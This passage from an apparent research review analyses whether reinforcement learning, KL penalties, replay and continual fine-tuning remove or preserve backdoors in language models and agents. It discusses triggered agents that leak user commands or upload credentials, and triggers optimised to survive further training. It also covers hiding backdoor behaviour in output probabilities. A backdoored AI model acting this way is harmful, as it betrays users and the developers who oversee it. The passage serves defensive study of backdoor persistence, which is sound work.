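The same two conditions hold in the other studies. Zhan and colleagues did not penalize uploading credentials. In the β = 0 runs, the backdoor leaked the user's commands without interrupting the coding task, so a reward for completing the task would not have discouraged it even if the trigger had appeared.

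An outcome reward acts against a backdoor that interferes with the task. Boisvert and colleagues built one that sends a web-browsing agent to an attacker's site. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 69%, and task success fell to 5%, compared with 14% to 16% for similar agents whose backdoor only leaked data. About 5% would be expected if every hijacked task failed and the other 31% succeeded at the usual rate. If training sampled the trigger, a normal response would then earn about 0.15 more reward on average than a backdoored one.

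A reward gap of 0.15 is enough for the size of β to matter. By the formula for the optimal policy, and treating all prompts alike, it would reduce this backdoor from 69% to about 10% at β = 0.05, and to practically zero at β = 0.001. A destructive backdoor on sampled prompts would therefore test active preservation much better than a leak on prompts that training never samples. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning on this agent, but they suggest trying process reward models, which score individual steps and might penalize a leak even when the task succeeds. This would fix the reward, but the trigger would still have to appear during training.

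The paper also suggests in its conclusion that outcome-based reinforcement learning might reinforce a backdoor, because backdoored agents complete their tasks well. But on prompts without the trigger, the reward cannot directly reinforce the backdoor for task success or penalize it for a leak. Any reinforcement would have to come through shared weights, and this run could not have revealed it because the attack success rate was already 99.7%.

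High scores can also hide change when they are measured over many attempts per prompt. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter agent acquired its backdoor during pretraining. Its ASR was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO (which trains on pairs of better and worse responses) and 92.7% after GRPO. With a rare string as the trigger, the ASR was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%, respectively. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts showed the backdoor. If the backdoor fired in 90% of attempts on some prompt and training cut this to 20%, the prompt would still count as a success 99.9% of the time. The stable 92% shows that GRPO did not remove the backdoor, but the backdoor might have become much less reliable.

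### A game-playing agent that partly lost its backdoor

Outside language models, at least one backdoor faded during reinforcement learning. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) took a backdoored agent for the two-player Atari game Surround and trained it further against normal opponents with PPO, the method from which GRPO derives. The paper describes no reference model or KL term. PPO as usually used for games limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, but does not keep it close to a fixed starting model.

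The agent's attack success rate fell from 83.2% to 78.5% after 64,000 further game steps, to about 70% after 102,400, and to 69.5% after 128,000. The researchers tested over 1,000 games, so sampling error cannot explain the drop. General damage to the agent is an unlikely cause, because its ordinary score rose slightly, from 9.0 to 9.4. When an opponent used the trigger heavily, the agent scored 0.7 before the extra training and 3.1 after it, so most of the vulnerability remained.

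Unlike the language models, this agent probably encountered its trigger during the extra training. The trigger is an opponent doing nothing for four time steps in a row, which a normal opponent might also do now and then. The backdoor makes the agent play badly, so the reward would discourage it whenever that happened. Liu and colleagues compare the extra training to lowering the trigger's frequency in the original training. Against a normal opponent, however, the agent showed the backdoor behaviour only 0.7% of the time, so the reward had few chances to discourage it. Spillover from ordinary play could also have caused some of the decline.

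We can learn little about language models from the speed of the decline, because the network is far smaller and a game step is a single move rather than an update. But in language models too, a backdoor can persist for a long time with no reference model, even while training slowly erodes it. So if ASR stays roughly level over a dozen updates, training may be eroding the backdoor slowly or not at all.

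### Comparing zero with a very small penalty

If their reward was an ordinary one, the runs at β = 0 show that a backdoor can survive a short period of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They don't show that a penalty has no effect when one is used, because none of the studies varied β alone. Backdoors also survived in the runs at β = 0.001, but the two studies also differ in the models, the backdoor, the starting ASR, the learning rate and the number of steps.

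Adding a matched run to either study would take little extra work but would probably be uninformative. If ASR stays at 95% without a penalty, a run with one has little room to preserve more of the backdoor. At 20%, the penalised run of Zhan and colleagues showed no erosion, which gives no reason to expect much at β = 0 either. The comparison is useful only if training without the penalty erodes some of the backdoor.

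A better experiment would begin at β = 0 and increase the learning rate or the number of steps until ASR clearly falls while ordinary performance holds up. The researcher would then repeat the run with a penalty and compare the two runs at equal steps and at equal distance from the starting model. If ASR fell only when ordinary performance collapsed, that would mean the backdoor is hard to remove by reinforcement learning on ordinary prompts, whatever the value of β.

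The length of the runs also matters because Springer and colleagues' analysis allows for old behaviour that stays intact at first and then degrades quickly as the gradients change direction. Runs of 12, 22 or 150 small updates would end too early to show whether backdoors follow that pattern. The backdoor may therefore be less stable than in these runs when developers train for thousands of steps without a penalty.

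### Rises in attack success

Some of the backdoors became more active during reinforcement learning. In Zhan and colleagues' largest model, activation rose from 6% to 12% when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task. In a strengthened 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 34% to 42% in the same setting. The biggest change, from 51% to 70%, was in the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with their earlier data split.

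The first two rises could easily be chance. If the measurements were independent, the rise from 6% to 12% would be 1.5 standard errors and the rise from 34% to 42% would be 1.2. They are not quite independent, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts before and after training. If all six prompts that triggered the backdoor before training still did so afterwards, the probability of six new successes and no losses by chance would be about 3%. If some prompts stopped triggering it, the evidence would be weaker. The rise from 51% to 70% is harder to attribute to chance. It would be 2.8 standard errors if the measurements were independent, and even the least favourable pattern of gains and losses across the prompts gives a probability below 5%.

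Considering only the largest changes would exaggerate the evidence. The study contains 17 comparisons of ASR before and after reinforcement learning, across both divisions of the data, both trigger positions, and the ordinary and strengthened backdoors. ASR rose in nine, fell in three and stayed the same in five. Each fall was one point, while five of the rises were four points or more. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time, and the comparisons are not fully independent because some involve the same trained model tested in two settings. There may be a slight upward tendency, but the data do not settle it. The researchers say they have not resolved what caused the rises or whether they are reproducible.

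Neither active preservation of the backdoor nor failure to remove it predicts a rise in attack success rate (ASR), and the penalty is unlikely to be the cause. The reference model in this kind of training is normally the one from the start of reinforcement learning, after supervised fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor. If that model has an ASR of 51%, the penalty favours keeping ASR at 51% rather than returning it to the attacker's original 100%. A climb to 70% moves the model away from its reference, so the penalty would, if anything, have limited the increase.

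The way the researchers measured ASR could make a small change look large. They generated one response per prompt and always chose the most likely next token. Suppose a response depends on a single token, and the token that leads to the backdoor behavior has a probability of 49% while the only alternative has 51%. The response then counts as a failure, but if the backdoor token rises to 51%, it counts as a success. With an ASR near 50%, many prompts may have been close to this boundary, and slightly strengthening the backdoor could have turned 19 of them from failures into successes. This would fit with the tiny updates, and with the largest rise starting from an ASR of 51% rather than 2% or 99%.

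Better general ability could also explain the rise. The attack succeeded only if the agent wrote a correctly formatted command with the right file and address, so an agent that learned to write cleaner commands would also carry out the attack more reliably. According to Zhan and colleagues, researchers in the 2024 sleeper-agents study found a slight rise in one of their reinforcement learning runs and suggested that either noise or improved capability caused it. This explanation doesn't fit the 30-billion-parameter model well, since its ASR doubled while its score on ordinary tasks fell slightly, although that score is a poor measure of formatting.

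The updates may also have strengthened the backdoor itself through shared weights, since reinforcement learning on software tasks makes useful commands more likely and the backdoor response is also a command. Alternatively, the SFT may have partly suppressed the backdoor, as pirate training did in the Llama models, and reinforcement learning may have weakened that suppression. The models did not become more inclined to upload credentials in general, since they did so on none of the 100 prompts without the trigger.

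Recording the probability of the backdoor command at each checkpoint would help to separate these accounts. If the agent has only become better at formatting commands, it should begin the malicious command about as often as before but complete it with fewer mistakes. If the backdoor has become stronger, the agent should begin the command more often. Setting β to zero and repeating the run in which ASR rose from 51% to 70% would then test the role of the penalty. If the penalty was restraining the rise, ASR should climb further without it.

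## Backdoored models trained with a term that holds old behaviour in place

Training on a series of new tasks, unlike the reinforcement learning runs on language models, can weaken a backdoor enough to show whether protecting old behaviour preserves it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared such training with and without protection for the model's existing behaviour. Its results are the strongest evidence that this protection can also preserve a backdoor.

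### Replay and freezing

The researchers put the backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B while teaching it to label film-review sentences as positive or negative (SST-2). When the trigger followed a sentence, the model replied "sorry, I cannot answer that". They then trained the model on clean SST-2 data, which left ASR at 100%. Next, they trained it on two new tasks, school mathematics (GSM8K) and short programming problems (MBPP). They ran this last stage in three ways, all without the trigger.

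| Training on the new tasks | ASR | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, new tasks only | 67% | 81% | 46% | 46% |
| All weights, with clean SST-2 data replayed | 100% | 88% | 41% | 46% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95% | 58% | 10% |

Training on the new tasks alone lowered the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) by 33 points, and replaying clean examples of the old task prevented the entire drop. In this comparison, replay actively preserved the backdoor, even though none of the replayed examples contained the trigger.

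The first-order formula shows how this can happen. With replay, each step follows the sum of two gradients:

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\approx-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}\big(G_{\text{new}}+G_{\text{replay}}\big).$$

If training on the new tasks weakens the backdoor and training on the replayed data strengthens it, the two effects can cancel. The replay gradient is small while the model does well on SST-2 and grows when the new tasks make it worse, so it moves the weights used for SST-2 back toward their earlier values. A triggered prompt here is an SST-2 sentence with a few extra tokens, so the model probably processes it with many of the same weights.

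Cui and colleagues also derive a bound. If the weights move by at most $\Delta$ and the loss on the clean task does not rise, then

$$L_{\text{bd}}^{\text{after}}\le L_{\text{bd}}^{\text{before}}+\frac{s}{2}\Delta^2-v\,\Delta\,G\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the backdoor gradient and the clean-task gradient, $G$ limits the size of both, and $s$ and $v$ are positive constants. The closer the two gradients are in direction, the lower the bound. The researchers conclude that with perfectly aligned gradients, fine-tuning cannot raise the backdoor loss at all. That follows only if $\Delta$ is at most $2vG/s$, because the squared term dominates for larger movements.

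The frozen run is weaker evidence than the replay run. Its accuracy on programming was 10%, compared with 46% for the other two runs, so the model failed to learn one of the new tasks. The backdoor may have survived for that reason alone.

### A trigger chosen to survive

Cui and colleagues searched for trigger tokens that made the backdoor gradient point in nearly the same direction as the clean SST-2 gradient, rather than using an ordinary trigger. This in effect builds in the gradient compatibility that Zhan and colleagues measured, so replaying SST-2 data is close to the best case for this backdoor's survival.

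They trained models with other backdoors in the same two stages, using replay in the second. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at release, after training on clean SST-2 data, and after training on the new tasks.

| Backdoor | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens as trigger | 100% → 70% → under 30% | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Trigger optimised for initial success | 100% → 91% → 15% | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
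| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% → 51% | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| Trigger optimised for gradient alignment | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

Replay did not preserve the backdoors in the first two rows. In most of these cases, the clean SST-2 data had already caused much of the decline in the first stage, and replaying the same kind of data was unlikely to reverse it. There is no run without replay for these triggers, so replay may still have slowed their decline. The edited models stayed at around 50%, but this is hard to interpret because their attack followed a separate set-up, and a score near 50% could be chance if the target was one of the two sentiment labels.

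Gradient alignment doesn't fully explain the results either. The cosine similarity between the backdoor and clean gradients was 0.60 for the optimised trigger and 0.20 for the rare tokens. Cui and colleagues describe 0.20 as misalignment, but it is positive, so clean training should have strengthened the rare-token backdoor. Instead, its ASR fell from 100% to 70%. One reason may be that they defined the similarity on gradients with respect to the model's last-layer token representations. The similarity between gradients with respect to the weights need not have the same sign.

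The 33-point gap in the main comparison also seems to rest on one run per method. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) gives some idea of how much such results can vary. After 25 passes over clean data at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a backdoor in a model that reasons in internal vectors had an ASR of 33% with no weight decay, 69% with a decay of 0.01 and 0% with a decay of 0.1. In the usual form of weight decay, a setting of 0.01 shrinks each weight by only one part in a million per step at this learning rate. That seems too little to add 36 points of ASR, so variation between runs may explain much of the difference. At learning rates of $3\times10^{-5}$ or less, ASR stayed at 99% or 100% whatever the decay.

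Other attackers have also tied a backdoor to behaviour that the developer will protect. *BadGCL* (2026) studies networks that learn a series of tasks from graphs. It bounds the backdoor loss by the clean loss on the first task plus any increase in that loss that the anti-forgetting method allows. A developer who protects the first task then also protects the backdoor. But the bound is this tight only if the attacker has already minimised several other terms, so it describes a well-made attack rather than backdoors in general. Fu and colleagues built the unusual image backdoor that reached students through clean images. They trained the teacher to keep giving normal answers to triggered images while raising the probability of refusal words towards a target of up to 20%. This hid the behaviour in the output probabilities, which a KL term compares.

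Replay trains the model on correct answers from a dataset, whereas a KL penalty trains it to match a backdoored reference model. Replay also uses prompts from the old task. A KL penalty applied during training on programming would affect the model's behaviour on SST-2 sentences only through shared weights, so it could protect that behaviour much less.

### KL terms on backdoored models

No published experiment appears to have varied the KL coefficient β with a backdoored reference model and reported the attack success rate (ASR), although one may exist. Several studies come close, but their results do not all agree.

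Learning without Forgetting, an older method for image classifiers, is more like the KL penalty than replay is. While the model learns a new task, an extra loss keeps its old-task outputs on the new images close to those of the earlier model. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) put backdoors into the first of five tasks and then trained on the rest without the trigger. In their illustrative test, three standard attacks failed after two or three new tasks despite the extra loss. Over all five tasks, the three attacks had average attack success rates of 73% to 75%, but the rates fell markedly in the later tasks.

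Guo and colleagues then used the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to select the neurons that mattered most to the clean first task, and placed a backdoor in them. This backdoor averaged 90% under the same method. They also compared these neurons with randomly chosen ones under a different anti-forgetting method, and the backdoor in the random neurons began to fail at the second task. So a term that holds clean outputs in place can fail to protect an ordinary backdoor while a carefully placed one survives. But these experiments compare backdoors under the same training, so they cannot show how much faster the ordinary ones would have faded without the term.

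*Patcher* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) adds KL terms to supervised fine-tuning of language models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. The defender estimates the trigger from one reported failure and trains the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without it. Two KL terms, each weighted equally with the refusal loss, keep the model close to its backdoored original on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, this training reduced the attack success rate from 91–99% to 0–5% across five attacks and four task datasets.

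A KL term towards a backdoored model therefore does not necessarily preserve the backdoor when the training data include triggered prompts with the right answer and the term excludes those prompts, as the earlier argument about sampling predicts. This is weaker evidence about an ordinary run, where nothing acts on triggered prompts directly and even weak protection through shared weights might matter.

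The comparison methods in the same study include plain fine-tuning and two versions with constrained updates, which presumably limit how far the weights can move. The version with an ℓ2 constraint, on the overall size of the change, ended with a higher ASR than plain fine-tuning in 11 of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset. It ended lower in one and level in eight. Most of the gaps were only one to three points, because plain fine-tuning had removed very little. Where it had removed more, the constraint made a visible difference:

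| Sleeper-agent attack on Llama | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | ℓ2 constraint | ℓ∞ constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91% | 78% | 91% | 79% |
| AGNews | 99% | 85% | 99% | 94% |

The ℓ2 constraint kept all 13 or 14 points that plain fine-tuning removed. The ℓ∞ version, which would limit the largest change to any single weight, kept almost none in one case and most in the other. This is evidence that keeping a model near its starting point can preserve a backdoor with an unremarkable trigger. But the constraint acts on the weights rather than the outputs, and the repairs may have included the reported triggered prompt, in which case the runs were not trigger-free.

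A KL penalty towards a clean reference model should keep out new bad behaviour. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested this for GRPO in a decentralised setting, where an attacker can supply poisoned responses. Penalties with β at 0.01 and 0.1 gave minimal protection against learning the poisoned behaviour, and they slowed learning when there was no attack. This failure is not surprising, because the formula for the optimal policy implies that a reward advantage of 1 shifts the log-odds by 10 even at β = 0.1. When training never samples the trigger, however, a backdoor erodes only as a side effect, and a weaker constraint might be enough to preserve it.

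### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment tests more directly whether a KL term on one set of prompts can preserve behaviour on others. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is similar to a backdoor eroding under ordinary training, since in both cases training on some prompts changes the model's old behaviour on others, although here the old behaviour is good and the change is harmful.

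Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. To the loss they added λ times the KL divergence from the original model, computed only on the narrow training data. A judge model then scored answers to 24 general questions and to held-out questions from the training domain. Each cell gives the share of misaligned answers to the general questions, then the share in the training domain.

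| λ | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% / 51.6% | 25.3% / 22.7% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 26.3% / 16.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% / 52.5% | 23.5% / 22.1% | 15.4% / 53.4% | 19.6% / 16.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% / 50.2% | 18.4% / 19.6% | 10.3% / 52.5% | 13.8% / 15.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% / 25.7% | 3.0% / 9.2% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% / 7.5% | 0.0% / 0.6% | 0.0% / 6.6% | 0.1% / 3.5% |

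At λ = 0.03, the model trained on code learned to write insecure code almost as well as it did without the penalty, but its misalignment on general questions was 87% lower. With medical and security advice, misalignment fell by nearly half, again with little loss in the training domain. The KL term therefore preserved behaviour on prompts it never covered, while still letting the model learn the new task. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern holds across all four datasets, and a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results at λ = 0.1.

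This comparison matches the runs on what the model learned, but not on how far it moved during training. General misalignment may develop later in training than the narrow skill. If so, stopping the unpenalised run early could have had the same effect as the penalty.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect on backdoors. Harmful advice and pirate speech are both very unlikely under the original model, so the KL term penalises them far more than it would penalise ordinary helpful answers. The behaviour it protected was also the model's general way of answering, which a very wide range of prompts share. A backdoor with a rare trigger probably has less in common with the training prompts, unless its maker designed it to.

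Some terms that tie a model to its original also fail to protect it. Kaczér and colleagues penalised changes in the model's internal features on the same data, but this had almost no effect on general misalignment at any of five strengths. Mixing in 5% ordinary instruction data reduced general misalignment much more, from 25.3% to 2.3% in the legal case. When the original model wrote the answers for the mixed-in data, the rate was 1.3%. Training on a model's own samples roughly minimises a forward KL divergence from it, so this variant combines replay with a KL term. If the original model had a backdoor, the same method might help preserve it.

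Strong penalties limited new learning. On arithmetic problems with the meanings of the operators swapped, plain fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model trained with λ = 0.1 scored 0% or 1%, the same as with no training. In a separate GRPO experiment on mathematics, accuracy was 66% before training and, after training, 91% at β = 0, 88% at 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and 61% at 1.0. Coefficients from the two kinds of training are not comparable, but a developer would notice a penalty at the upper end of either range because the model would stop learning.

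The protection may also last only as long as the penalty is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo, Turner and others in which a KL term suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment spread after a little further training without the term. If backdoors behave the same way, a backdoor preserved by a KL penalty could start to erode as soon as a later developer trained the model without the penalty.

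## Runs that differ only in the KL penalty: forgetting and weight changes

No one seems to have varied the KL coefficient β on a backdoored model, but several groups have varied it on clean ones. These studies track ordinary skills that the new training does not exercise. If the KL penalty protects those skills, it might protect a backdoor in the same way.

### Forgetting with and without the penalty

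Chen and colleagues trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one target task at a time. The tasks were following format instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a given number. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the target task. The drop is the average fall in accuracy across the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests.

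The table compares SFT on a larger model's answers with GRPO at β = 0.05, in percentage points. A negative drop means the other skills improved slightly.

| Model and target task | SFT, gain / drop | GRPO, gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
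| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues then ran GRPO without the KL penalty (β = 0). The balance between gain and drop stayed similar for every model and task except the Llama models trained on IFEval. They conclude that the penalty does not explain why GRPO causes so much less forgetting than SFT.

That conclusion is sound, but it leaves open whether the penalty can protect a skill that training is eroding. In five of the six rows, the penalised run dropped by 0.2 points or less. If the unpenalised run forgot about as little, there was almost no forgetting to prevent. The backdoor runs at β = 0 had the same limitation, since ASR barely moved. The exception, Llama on IFEval, is the only row in which GRPO forgot noticeably even with the penalty, so there was something to protect. Presumably those models forgot more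 without the penalty.

An average over five tests can also hide a narrow loss. A drop of 3.4 points could come from a small decline on every test or a 17-point decline on one. A behaviour as specific as a backdoor could disappear completely without changing an average like this.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to the training data. GRPO trains the model on answers it already gives, while SFT uses answers from elsewhere. In their simulation, the probability of the model's answers has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. To reach the same gain, SFT drew probability away from the old peak, reducing the model's overlap with it by 0.12, while reinforcement learning moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact.

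The result depends on the starting point. Starting from a single hump, reinforcement learning lost slightly more than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). Starting from two humps, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the researchers moved the target further away. The simulation has no prompts, so it cannot represent a behaviour that appears only on prompts outside the training data.

The tests on real models are more persuasive. SFT on answers the model generated once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the usual accuracy on the target task.

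Shenfeld and colleagues give a more exact account for rewards of 0 or 1, which also explains how a run with β = 0 can stay close to its start. Suppose that the starting model gives correct answer A to a prompt 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcing the correct answers in proportion to how often they occur leads to 75% A and 25% B. The KL divergence from the starting model is then

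$$-\log(0.3+0.1)\approx0.92,$$

which is the smallest possible value for a model that always answers correctly. SFT on a dataset that always gives answer B would lead to a divergence of 2.30 for the same accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning without a penalty converges to the closest correct policy. Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, so in practice this is only a tendency.

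The example also suggests why a small β changes so little. With β = 0.05, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by $e^{20}$, about 500 million, but doesn't change the three-to-one ratio between A and B. The penalised optimum is therefore almost exactly the same 75/25 split, and runs with and without the penalty should move towards nearly the same behaviour on the training prompts. The penalty would make more difference if the unpenalised run collapsed onto one correct answer, which does happen in practice.

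### Training that forgets heavily

Training could turn out differently when the reward has no natural ceiling, because the model can keep changing to raise its score slightly. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a case. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, using GRPO with a reward model that scored the chat answers. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

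| Model | Before chat training | After, no KL term | After, reverse KL | After, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.9% | 4.1% | 34.4% | 35.8% |
| 1.7B | 58.6% | 35.0% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| 4B | 69.8% | 56.0% | 23.6% | 62.3% |

Without a KL term, the smallest model lost nearly all of its mathematical ability, even though it learned only from its own chat answers. A model that learns from its own samples can therefore still lose old skills. The difference from Chen and colleagues' results may come from the type of reward, the length of the chat runs (600 or 800 steps), or the use of models that reason at length before answering.

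The KL terms protected mathematical ability in five of the six cases, but they applied only to replayed mathematics prompts, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would have applied to the chat prompts. The experiment therefore shows what a KL term can do when it covers the old behaviour. To cover a backdoor in the same way, the KL term would have to include triggered prompts, which a developer who did not know the trigger could not add deliberately. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also found that a KL term on replayed data prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data.

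The protection can fail even with coverage. Reverse KL, the usual direction in reinforcement learning, left the 4-billion-parameter model far worse at mathematics than training without a KL term did. The researchers had chosen its coefficient, 0.001, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and it may not have suited the larger one.

Results for SFT with a KL term conflict too. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, added a reverse KL penalty towards the starting model. At low strengths the penalty did not reduce forgetting, and at higher strengths it suppressed new learning without preserving old skills. But *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a coefficient of 0.001 substantially reduced forgetting and even slightly improved learning. That study trained LoRA adapters, which may partly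 explain the disagreement. A penalty's effect on old skills appears to depend on the rest of the training setup, so a single null result with GRPO should not settle whether a KL penalty preserves backdoors.

### Counting changed weights

Comparing the weights before and after training is another way to look for an effect of the penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. After training, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it. In publicly available models trained with SFT, the share was only 6% to 15%.

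The wording does not make clear whether the run without the penalty also lacked gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. If it did, removing both changed the result by only one point, so neither seems to matter much for this measure, unless their effects cancelled out. The paper does not report β for this pair, so the penalty may have been weak.

"Unchanged" here means that a weight's stored value stayed the same. The models store their weights in bfloat16, where neighbouring values near 0.02, for example, are about 0.00012 apart. If each step moves a weight by at most 0.000001, an optimiser that keeps a more precise copy of the weights needs about 60 steps in the same direction before the stored value changes. Without such a copy, each step is lost to rounding.

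Mukherjee and colleagues also count two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance affects only weights smaller than about 0.002, because larger bfloat16 values are more than 0.00001 apart. Its effect varies greatly between models. Making the tolerance a thousand times smaller reduced the share of weights counted as unchanged from 80.8% to 52.5% for one model trained with PPO, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeek's mathematics model, which was trained with GRPO.

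Training could disrupt a backdoor even if it left 70% of a model's weights unchanged. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the other 30% is about 2 billion weights. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined more closely, the changes were spread over nearly all layers and weight matrices. If a behaviour depended on just 20 weights, each with an independent 30% chance of changing, the probability that none changed would be below one in a thousand.

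Changes to a minority of the weights can also account for everything a model learns. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had stayed unchanged the first time, and the resulting models did as well as the originals or better. Such changes can presumably also disrupt an old behaviour. But moving a weight by one rounding step may have no noticeable effect on a backdoor that uses it.

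In Shenfeld and colleagues' higher-precision runs, the large share of unchanged weights disappeared, which makes the count even less informative. That share had come from rounding, so it cannot show that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged.

The comparison supports Chen and colleagues' explanation in one respect, because the source of the responses affected the size of the updates far more than the KL penalty did. SFT on the model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unfamiliar to the model left only about 7% unchanged.

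### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. In their language models, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. All their reinforcement learning runs on language models were done without a KL penalty (β = 0), so a penalty cannot explain the low forgetting in those runs.

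The relationship was much tighter, at 96%, in their digit-recognition experiment. The small network first learned to classify both digits and clothes, then trained only on digits. Each input included an extra number, +1 for digits and −1 for clothes. The second stage never included an input with −1, so it didn't cover the old behaviour, much like training that never includes a backdoor's trigger. Updates on digits still damaged the classification of clothes, and the damage grew with the distance moved. However, clothes also look very different from digits, while a triggered prompt may differ from an ordinary one by only a few tokens.

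This experiment bears on Gao and colleagues' 2022 suggestion that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping. Their suggestion was about rewards, not forgotten skills. Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiments included GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1, GRPO without a penalty, and checkpoints from the middle of training. They report that one curve relates distance to forgetting across methods. If the penalised runs also follow that curve, stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance would have preserved the old task equally well.

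Later evidence from language models fits this view but doesn't test it as directly. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models were fine-tuned on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as they moved further from their starting points, though less so in larger models. The researchers didn't compare penalised and unpenalised runs at the same distance, which they would have needed to do to test the early-stopping account.

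A KL penalty can clearly affect the outputs it covers. In June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared runs that differed only in a small KL penalty. It found that the penalty made the models' written reasoning less faithful to what they did, perhaps by pulling that reasoning back towards the reference model's.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. They pooled 18 results from two small models, three tasks and three training methods, and distances may not be comparable across tasks. The smaller Llama model moved 70.6 when it learned Countdown with GRPO and lost nothing on the other tests. It moved only 39.3 when trained with SFT on its own answers to MMLU questions, but lost 34.6 points.

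Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between SFT and GRPO, which usually changed the weights little and caused little forgetting. Among the six GRPO results, distances ranged from 0.4 to 70.6, but no drop exceeded 1.6 points, and the run that moved furthest had the smallest drop. A penalty that shortened the distance in these runs would have had almost no forgetting to prevent. Six results from different tasks cannot rule out a relationship within one task, which is where β = 0.05 and β = 0 are compared.

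Forgetting may depend on which parts of the network training changes, as well as on how much the model's outputs change. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares how much SFT and reinforcement learning damage a model's circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits but learned the new task more slowly. The researchers argue that output divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting. This would matter even more for a backdoor, because two models' outputs could change equally on ordinary prompts while training damaged the circuit that responds to the trigger in only one of them.

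### From forgotten skills to backdoors

The skills in these studies are broad, and training often exercises part of them. Countdown requires arithmetic, as do mathematics tests, and almost every training prompt involves following instructions. The reward therefore helps maintain the old skill, and the KL penalty applies to some of the outputs that depend on it. Neither directly supports a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training, so a KL penalty should protect such a backdoor less than it protects an ordinary skill.

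When the training data lacks the trigger, less of the training also works against the backdoor. Chat training can change the style and length of nearly every answer, including answers to mathematics questions, but it need not change the response to a rare string of tokens unless that response uses the same weights. In the two-weight example, whether the weights were shared determined whether β had any effect. The trigger's absence could therefore make a backdoor last longer than a skill while leaving less change for the penalty to prevent.

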